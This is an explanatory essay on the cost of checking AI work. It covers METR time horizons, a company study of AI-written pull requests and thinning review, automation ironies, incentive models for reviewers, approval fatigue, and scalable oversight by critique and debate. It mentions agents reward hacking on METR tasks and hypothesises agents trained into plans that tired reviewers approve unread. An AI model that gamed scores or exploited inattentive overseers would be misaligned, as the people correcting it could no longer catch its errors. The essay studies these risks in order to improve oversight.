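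Many professional tasks are somewhere in between. In the GDPval figures discussed earlier, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a draft. An expert who reviews everything at that pace can work at most 3.7 times as fast (404 divided by 109), even if the AI is instant and always right.

Rejecting bad work usually takes less work than approving good work. A reviewer can reject a program after one failed test, but before approving it has to look everywhere a serious mistake could be. As an AI improves and fewer of its drafts have obvious faults, a careful reviewer may therefore spend longer on the average draft.

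Length alone doesn't necessarily make work hard to check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what the programmer has already tried.

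To check long work that is hard to verify, a reviewer has to reconstruct the decisions behind it. Suppose an AI spends a day producing a sales forecast, and in the first few minutes it drops every customer without a postcode. Its later steps are all correct, and the report reads well. The reviewer will find the mistake only by going back to the raw data or to a record of what the AI did. Longer tasks contain more of these decisions. The reviewer can skip reconstructing them only if a test can measure everything that matters about the result, as it can when all that matters is how fast a program runs.

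### How long are the tasks that AI can do?

To calculate the time horizons introduced earlier, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. They don't measure how long an agent works unattended, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

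For someone deciding what to delegate, the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon. On METR's older suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those two points, gives success rates of about 71% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. Success falls so gradually with task length that there is no obvious length below which a user can safely stop checking. The same curve would reach 99% only for tasks of a few seconds, though this is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

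METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite, and most of the results fell within the earlier confidence intervals. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that draws on METR's data file, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours on the new suite (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its log on May 8, 2026. It put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that it can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours with its current tasks. The log had no later entry when Metavert read it on October 6, so it gives no estimate for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

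These horizons come from tasks that are unusually easy to check. METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can evaluate. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. A longer horizon therefore shows that AI can do longer tasks where c, the cost of checking, is small, but it is much weaker evidence about work where c is large.

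Even on these tasks, METR supplements automatic scores by searching the runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Several people then review the suspicious runs. The roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation should in theory take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks, partly because of technical failures and partly because of this checking.

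### The measurability gap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* builds a theory of the whole economy on the difference between doing work and checking it. In simplified form, it gives each task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

Doubling the computing power halves the first cost and leaves the second unchanged. The feedback delay, or the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right, ranges from milliseconds for an error in a program to years for a venture capital investment. Experts can often check work faster because they can foresee an outcome without waiting for it, but they also charge more. If an expert checks twice as fast as a novice but earns three times as much, each of the expert's checks costs 50% more than a novice's.

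The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a human wage, minus the share that people can afford to check. The gap widens as computing power grows, because AI can do more tasks cheaply but people can't check any more than before.

The gap is an imperfect measure of how much work firms might automate without being able to check it. Suppose AI can cheaply do 60 tasks out of 100 and people can afford to check 50, but only 40 tasks meet both conditions. The gap is 10 percentage points, but AI can cheaply do 20 tasks that people can't afford to check. The paper also defines a *verifiable share*, here the 40 tasks that meet both conditions, which is a better guide to how much a firm can safely delegate.

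The cost to verify also combines the work of checking with the exposure to missed errors, which the cost formula used earlier keeps separate. The paper calculates it by applying an expert's wage to the whole feedback delay, although an investor doesn't spend five years checking one investment. Its justification is that the person who approved the investment remains liable for all that time. But this liability depends on L, the damage from a missed error, as well as on c. A high cost to verify may therefore mean that checking takes a lot of work, or that a quick check leaves people exposed to a mistake for years.

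### Can human checking become more productive?

The theory predicts a widening gap only if human checking doesn't speed up as fast as AI does. The paper assumes this difference instead of deriving it, since its formula for verification doesn't include computing power. The claim is also partly true by definition, because the paper counts a check as execution instead of verification once it becomes measurable, as when a unit test replaces a reviewer's judgment. Verification is then whatever nobody has automated yet. How much remains is an empirical question, and for some kinds of programming it may be very little.

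The paper suggests ways to make checking more productive. Better tools could condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, and people could gain experience through simulated practice. The paper claims only that human time can't keep up without such help.

People can also spend more of their time checking. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers spend seven hours a day writing code and one hour reviewing it. If AI takes over the writing, they can review for all eight hours and check eight times as much code without working faster. But the team can make this change only once, and an AI that wrote 20 times as much code as the engineers did would still produce more than they could review.

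The theory implies that companies should scale up automation only as fast as they can trust it, advice that Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI*. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from software.

### When a company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

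By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 they averaged in early 2025. AI's contribution to this increase is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use it. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output per developer by 1.46. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

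He and colleagues report how the share of pull requests that got each kind of review changed. The table converts those shares into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests. The conversion assumes the earlier shares applied in early 2025, the baseline for the growth in volume.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
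| Human approval without comment | 50 | about 150 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments grew by about two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, but approved roughly twice as many without comment afterward. This supports the claim that careful human checking doesn't scale with AI output, but it doesn't show that it couldn't have, because the company was also automating reviews. AI reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%, and may have left people with less to point out. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers who commented as often as before may have been checking more code.

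Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored were somewhat slower to check. After the announcement, they took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size, and they received about 9% more human comments. They didn't need more rounds of revision. Some of the extra time is probably waiting, which delays the work but takes no effort from the reviewer.

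Running the AI also became more expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code, the main coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19. The cost to automate could still have fallen, because by then AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, and the tool probably still cost much less than the engineers' time.

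### What a flat revert rate can reveal

The company's measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier pull requests, declined slightly. If thinner review had let through much more broken code, developers would probably have had to undo more of it, so the decline is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Perhaps the AI's code had improved, automated review was catching the errors that people used to catch, or human reviewers had never caught many serious errors. In all three cases, the company could cut human review without much harm.

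But the revert rate leaves out errors that nobody has noticed yet, and noticing them could take longer than the study lasted. Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. As AI use grew, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They did find that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository (a project's store of code).

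A more basic weakness is that the revert rate is the share of a developer's pull requests that are reverts, so it measures how often the developer undoes changes, not how often colleagues undo the developer's own. Fast growth in pull requests also dilutes the rate, because reverts undo changes made earlier, when there were fewer pull requests. Reverts per developer still rose 1.4-fold. He et al. acknowledge the dilution and say they can't rule out costs to quality, such as code that is harder to maintain.

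They also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. With 3.1 times the volume, the company would have had about five times as many unmerged pull requests, and somebody presumably had to look at many of them before giving up.

### Who reviews AI code elsewhere?

Public records from open-source projects show that much AI-written code gets no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects, but cautions that maintainers may read a change without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people wrote pull requests with AI, projects closed most of them without an explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval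 and less scrutiny than core members.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people still review most AI-assisted code in a study of AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the typical rate for those that did was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a minority of prolific contributors caused it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate dropped below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

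When people do review AI code, it may take slightly more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no such increase at their company, so the extra work may depend on the project or on who submits the code.

### More code than releases

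A company with plenty of reviewers could still get less from AI than its coding speed suggests. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing and reviewing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting every kind of AI coding tool up to autonomous agents. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a finished version that users can install.

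| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. For a single stage where both inputs have equal weight (a simplification for illustration), the formula is

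output = (½ × AI output⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI output and human effort both start at 1, doubling AI output raises the total by 21%. Even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26% unless people also put in more effort.

The data are consistent with a human bottleneck, but checking is only part of it. Developers also have to test and polish a product and work out whether anyone wants it. A single release can contain more changes than before, and seventeen times as many lines of code probably isn't seventeen times as much useful work. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from how much people used the software. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers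 expect AI to relieve some of the later bottlenecks as it improves. If they are right, the elasticity estimated from the tools and work habits of 2022 to 2026 may not hold in the future.

Delegation can also fail to save time on the coding itself. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower when they used AI. Prompting the AI, waiting for it, and checking and repairing its work must together have taken more time than the AI saved. The tools were from early 2025, and later results are much more favourable. But He and colleagues found only a small and statistically insignificant gain in repositories created before 2022, compared with about 44% in newer ones. This may be partly because changes to an old codebase depend on more earlier decisions, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

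METR had trouble repeating the measurement because developers had changed how they worked. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers held back some tasks from the study because they expected AI to speed them up. Leaving those out would make AI look less useful than it is. Many developers also ran several agents at once, so the time from a task's start to its end no longer showed how much of their own time it took. Someone who supervises four agents for an hour may spend 15 minutes on each, or may mostly watch one and trust the rest.

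### Research without an automatic test

Software is a favourable case because programmers can test much of it automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied work that is much harder to verify. The researchers took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the central question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

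The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. People intervened to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers. The researchers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

A reviewer could easily have confirmed the numbers by running the code, but this wouldn't have shown whether the papers were any good. The main problems were the conclusions the agents drew and the ideas they gave up. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, after small or weak tests. In the paper on tabular data, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". To spot this kind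 of mistake, a reviewer has to work out why the agent gave up on an idea and know the field well enough to see that it deserved a better test.

Kirgis and colleagues say that experts need days for such a review, which is one reason they studied only two papers. Ordinary peer review takes less time but is much less dependable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Rerunning the review would have rejected about half of the papers the conference accepted. Someone who delegates research can therefore pay for days of an expert's time or accept a much higher chance of missing a serious flaw.

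These two papers would have been easy to reject because both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit. A paper that is almost right would take much longer to judge, and stronger agents will probably write more of those. But they may also write more clearly, which would make their papers easier to check. One reviewer complained that the text was so dense and full of hedges that it often obscured what the agent had done. The agents responded to criticism from AI reviewers mainly by adding caveats, which may have made this worse.

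Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but developers have since released stronger models. Even with the agents in the study, a researcher could benefit from delegating part of the work. The agents' literature reviews and handling of large experiments impressed the original authors. A researcher who delegated only those parts could check the code with tests and still decide which ideas to pursue.

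AI companies say they already save time by delegating research. In July 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card, the document describing its capabilities and risks, doesn't mention this contribution. The net time saved also depends on how long the researchers spent directing the model and checking its work.

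## Do people check less when failures become rare?

When an AI rarely makes mistakes, most checks of its work find nothing, which gives people a reason to stop checking. Engineers met this problem in factories and cockpits decades before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that companies that automate a process usually keep a human operator to watch it and take over if something goes wrong. The better the automation works, the less practice the operator gets, so their skills fade. But taking over requires more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong.

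An operator who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some plants tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

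*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where Bainbridge's ironies persisted. Strauch's 2017 tribute, which reuses the title *Ironies of Automation*, concluded that they remained unresolved despite decades of research and many accident investigations. It cites an early experiment in which people noticed system failures more reliably when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring automation.

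This research gives good reason to expect m, the chance that a check misses an error, to rise as automation improves. But some of the checks people give up may not have been worth doing.

### When is it right to stop checking?

A check pays for itself only if

error rate × chance of detection × loss > cost of the check

where the loss is the damage from an undetected error, less what it would cost to repair. Suppose a check costs $50 and finds 80% of errors. If each error costs $1,000, checking stops paying once the AI's error rate falls below 6.25% (50 divided by 800). If each error costs $100,000, checking pays until the rate falls below 0.0625%, or one task in 1,600. People who stop below the break-even rate are economising sensibly. Stopping above it is a lapse, because the checks would have prevented more damage than they cost.

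Undetected errors can jump even when people stop checking for sensible reasons. In the $1,000 case, a reviewer who checks everything when the AI's error rate is 6.25% misses errors in 1.25% of tasks. If the reviewer stops checking, undetected errors rise fivefold, to 6.25%. But the expected cost is $62.50 per task either way, because the saving on checks offsets the extra damage, and any further improvement in the AI lowers that cost. A rise in undetected errors therefore doesn't by itself show that people have become careless.

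Loss of skill raises the error rate at which checking breaks even. In the $1,000 case, that rate is 12.5% for a reviewer who is out of practice and finds only 40% of errors. If the actual error rate is 10%, this reviewer is right not to check, but a colleague who still finds 80% of errors should check.

People can also apply the rule correctly but use the wrong error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited hours who sets up projects for an AI, then reviews and repairs the results. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI leads to more successful projects, even though the worker spends less time reviewing each one, but it can lead to fewer successful projects if the worker overrates it.

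The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Setting up a project takes 90 minutes, and ten minutes of review has a 63% chance of fixing a project that the AI got wrong. The worker in the middle columns thinks the AI is twice as capable as it is, on Qi and Wang's scale.

| AI's true success rate | Success rate the worker believes | Review per project | Successes per 100 hours | Successes per 100 hours with accurate beliefs |
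|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 63% | 14 min | 49 | 50 |
| 68% | 90% | none | 46 | 53 |

This worker gets less done with the better AI until the AI's true success rate passes about 74%. The harm could be greater in practice, because in the model, a failed project is worthless but does no damage. The mistaken belief may also last, since someone who has stopped reviewing sees fewer of the AI's errors. Qi and Wang add that new AI models arrive so often that people's learning may not keep up.

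### The contracting paradox

Employees may not check work even when their employer wants them to, because the employer bears most of the loss from mistakes. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied how much people would have to be paid to check. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, they found that motivating people to oversee an AI costs more as the AI becomes more reliable, which they call the human–AI contracting paradox.

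A simple version is easy to derive. Suppose the firm can't see whether an employee checks the AI's work, but can see whether the finished task is correct, and pays a bonus B if it is. The AI is wrong with probability e. A check costs the employee c in time and effort, and finds an error with probability q. Without checking, the employee expects to earn B(1 − e). With checking, the employee expects B(1 − e + eq) − c. Checking is worth the employee's while only if

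B ≥ c / (e × q)

If the error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, the bonus has to be ten times as large. The firm also pays it on nearly every task, because the AI is usually right whether or not anybody checks.

In the next table, a check again costs $50 and finds 80% of errors, and each missed error costs the firm $100,000. The bonus is the employee's only pay for the task. The cost with checking is the expected bonus plus the damage from missed errors.

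| AI error rate | Bonus needed | Firm's cost per task with checking | Firm's cost per task without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $625 | $2,613 | $10,000 |
| 5% | $1,250 | $2,238 | $5,000 |
| 3% | $2,083 | $2,671 | $3,000 |
| 2% | $3,125 | $3,513 | $2,000 |
| 1% | $6,250 | $6,438 | $1,000 |

A better AI raises this firm's cost only in the middle of the table. As the error rate falls from about 5.6% to 2.8%, the bonus grows faster than the damage shrinks, and the firm's cost rises by a quarter. The firm then gives up on checking, and its cost falls with each further improvement. Once the error rate is below about 2.2%, the cost is lower than it ever was with checking. The rise is larger if employees are better at checking. If they caught 95% of errors, the firm's cost would more than double before it gave up on checking. If they caught half or fewer, its cost would never rise.

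Most of what the firm pays in bonuses is a gain for the employee, so it isn't a loss overall. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect, in which better AI raises workers' pay because a worker who shirks is more likely to succeed anyway. The main waste begins when the firm stops checking, which it does once the error rate falls to 2.8%. By the break-even rule, checking should continue until the rate falls to 0.0625%. At a rate of 2%, for example, a $50 check would prevent $1,600 of expected damage, but the firm goes without it because the bonus would cost more than $3,000.

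The paradox is weaker for well-paid work. If an expert already earns more per task than the required bonus, the firm can make part of that pay depend on accuracy at little extra cost. The paradox also assumes that the firm can't fine employees for errors, and that neither professional pride nor fear of dismissal motivates them to check. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the algebra.

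A more elaborate bonus may not solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct task, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the error rate, to sustain a given level of effort. Under any other rule based only on accuracy, such as a prize for a flawless month, pay must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/e (if employees value every dollar equally). This second limit is much milder because when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/e grows a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. The proof doesn't establish whether any scheme can keep pay growth that low.

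Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The firm makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks where it knows the right one, and pays a bonus to employees who correct it. In the example above, if the firm plants an error in one task out of 20, a bonus of $1,250 is enough. Employees who check earn it on 4% of tasks, so it costs the firm an average of $50 per task, however accurate the AI is. (A bounty on real errors would also average $50, but at an error rate of 0.1% it would have to be $62,500, and an employee would earn it about once in 1,250 tasks.)

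In simulations on survey and protein data, the scheme cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by roughly 70% to 80%. The simulations assumed that workers respond to the bonus exactly as the theory predicts.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also worked on the BCG experiment, tested whether real people make less effort with a better AI. He had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 job applications and decide whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so he knew the right answers. Each recruiter had either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew which kind they had, and they practised on the first 12 applications with feedback. They earned their usual hourly rate plus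 up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, opened fewer sections of it, and followed the AI's advice more often. Dell'Acqua reports that they were also less accurate. The difference was statistically significant on a ten-point score that took the recruiters' confidence into account, but not on whether they made the right decision.

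Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the plain accuracy of each group from the paper's regression results:

| | AI alone | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have overruled it on more than a tenth of the applications, usually when it was right. Judged by accuracy, they were sensible to make less effort and should have made even less. Collins concludes that simple prediction tasks like this one don't need a recruiter.

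Dell'Acqua's theory doesn't capture this because it assumes that anyone who makes the effort will decide correctly. He says he chose this assumption for simplicity and that the tension between AI quality and effort would remain without it. But recruiters working without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so extra effort was unlikely to improve much on the better AI.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, since it only just reached significance. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort, but recruiters may have reacted to the wording of the instructions instead of the percentages. The instructions said the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Even the better AI was wrong 15% of the time, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about AIs that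 rarely fail.

### Approving what an agent does

AI agents are often designed to ask for permission as they work, so a user may have to approve many actions during one task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, describes approval fatigue, in which users repeatedly approve these requests until they stop paying close attention. Users could instead watch the agent and interrupt when it goes wrong. The paper says this can catch mistakes early, but that agents produce plans, actions and text faster than people can follow.

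The evidence it gathers on users of agents is mostly developers' own accounts and observations of them at work. Some developers describe the work as stultifying. One study of experienced developers found that they assumed an agent would follow its plan, and that they became distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple problems hard to find and fix. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns that people scrutinize repeated requests less and less until they approve them by reflex, and that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

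These accounts make it believable that people pay less attention, but it is much harder to tell how much of this is a lapse. A high approval rate can't show this, because if an agent makes a mistake in one action out of 100, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its actions and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. The same difficulty applies to the company in the previous section whose reviewers roughly doubled their approvals without comment.

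Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go further and argue that supervising AI damages the abilities that supervision requires. Their evidence includes older research on automation, studies of people who lost skills or thought less critically when they used AI, and a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay study is about writing, and the paper itself calls it initial evidence. A direct test would measure how many errors the same people catch before and after several months of supervising agents. The risk may be greatest for beginners, who might never acquire the skills. Bainbridge raised a similar concern about automated plants, which relied on former manual operators whose successors would never have run a plant by hand.

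The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could produce agents whose plans are easy to skim and approve. For agents this is a hypothesis, but Wen and colleagues found something similar with human raters in an RLHF experiment.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks people to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt in time. Neither point shows that people will end up worse off, because that also depends on how quickly the agents' errors become rarer.

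### Which remedies could work?

Planted errors give employees a reason to check, and they also let an employer measure how well employees do it. If a reviewer finds only 20 of 50 planted errors, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests a break, a change of task or retraining. Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate was a mistake because operators would stop trusting the computer. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted might reduce this problem. But if the AI errs on one task in 1,000 and the employer plants errors in one in 20, about 98% of the errors that reviewers encounter are fakes, so they will mainly get better at finding fakes. The planted errors must therefore resemble the AI's own, which is hard to achieve when those are rare and subtle. The employer must also remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before somebody acts on them.

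Asking for fewer approvals is cheaper and is probably the best place to start for many agents. Suppose an agent requests 100 approvals a day and makes a mistake in 1% of its actions. Reviewing a request takes $1 of the user's time and catches 80% of mistakes. Five of the requests are for payments, where a mistake costs $10,000, and the rest are for minor edits, where a mistake costs $10. Reviewing the payments costs $5 and prevents $400 of expected damage, while reviewing the edits costs $95 and prevents less than $8. The user may also review each request more carefully when there are five instead of 100.

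This works only if somebody can tell beforehand which actions are dangerous. In the earlier sales forecast example, dropping the customers without a postcode looks like routine data cleaning, and a rule that requires approval only for payments and file deletions would allow it.

Firms could also pay for the checking itself. In the contracting paradox example, a firm that could see its employees check would need to pay only $50 per task at an error rate of 1%, instead of a $6,250 bonus, and checking would be well worth the price. Huang and colleagues found that even a modest reward for checking helps in their model. But firms can usually observe only signs of checking, such as time spent, clicks and comments, and employees can produce those without thinking, like Bainbridge's operators with their logs. The recruiters with the weaker AI took more time and clicked more, yet were barely more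 accurate than the AI alone. Such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and the position paper warns that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance.

Bastani and Cachon's research suggests that firms can pay less for checking when an AI's failures are predictable. Suppose an AI makes errors on 1% of tasks, all within one tenth of the tasks, and employees can recognise which tasks those are. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a bonus of $625 is enough there, and employees can safely accept everything else. The firm pays an average of about $61 per task in bonuses instead of more than $6,200. Users would need to learn where the failures are, which Cachon describes as a skill in its own right in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. In the same discussion, Alex Moehring of Purdue University suggests automating the cases where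 the AI is confident and giving people the harder ones. Both ideas are promising, but current models' stated confidence is still a poor guide to where they will fail.

According to the Wharton summary, some firms may prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The recruiter experiment is weak evidence for this, because recruiters with the weaker AI were right 75.4% of the time, while the better AI alone was right 85% of the time. A less reliable AI makes more sense where people can correct most of its errors and undetected errors do serious harm.

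None of these remedies helps much if the reviewers no longer know how to do the work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift, and Wharton Human AI Research reports a similar proposal to take AI away from time to time. Strauch notes that a lack of such practice contributed to an aviation accident. As AI improves, people give up more output whenever they practise without it. Bainbridge recognised that the most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training. Operators can use a simulator where practising on the real system is too risky, but it can include only the faults that its designers have thought of.

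## Can AI systems check work that people cannot?

Practice can preserve a reviewer's skills, but some delegated work is beyond what the reviewer could ever have judged alone. Supervising such work is the problem of *scalable oversight*. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines this as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The usual approach is to have AI help people check, so that their ability to do so grows along with AI's ability to do the work. If it succeeds, m (the chance that a check misses an error) stays low even on work the reviewer doesn't fully understand. The approach also has to save reviewers time, which is already scarce.

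### Critique, debate and recursive assistance

The simplest method is critique. One AI does the work, a second AI lists the faults it finds, and a person checks each item on the list. Someone reading a 2,000-line program may have little hope of noticing that it gets leap years wrong, but if the critic writes that line 840 treats 2100 as a leap year, the reader can confirm it in a minute. Critique assumes that people can recognise faults they might not have found themselves. It also depends on the critic finding the faults, so an empty list can mean either that the work is sound or that the critic missed something.

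Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question and attack each other's arguments. A judge reads the transcript and picks a winner, and developers can use the verdict to train the debaters. Ideally the dispute narrows with every turn. For example, one debater might say a sales forecast is too high, then that it leaves out some customers, and finally that the customer in row 212 is missing from the final table. The judge only has to look up row 212. Debate assumes that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it. Debate can fail if the false argument is too long for the honest debater to find the flaw, or if the judge prefers the more persuasive speaker.

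In recursive assistance, a person checking an audit, for example, asks an AI to split the job into smaller questions, such as whether the invoices match the ledger. If a question is still too hard, the AI splits it again, or another AI that people already trust helps answer it. The person then combines the answers. Two proposals from 2018 take this form: iterated amplification, by Christiano and colleagues, and recursive reward modelling, by Jan Leike and colleagues.

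This method assumes that hard judgments can be broken into easy ones and that small errors don't add up. If an audit has 100 parts, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing an undetected error, the whole audit has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Somebody also has to ask the right questions. In the earlier example where an AI dropped every customer without a postcode, checking the arithmetic in each part would not reveal that customers were missing.

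### Do judges gain accuracy or only confidence?

At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to write comments on faulty code written by AI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, they report that evaluators preferred these comments to human ones in 63% of cases, and that the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, though most of those tasks did not involve code.

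The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms. This improved accuracy, and it fits the assumption behind critique, because a programmer can usually confirm a reported bug by reading or running the code. A partner who receives ten objections to a business strategy has no equally quick way to tell which are valid.

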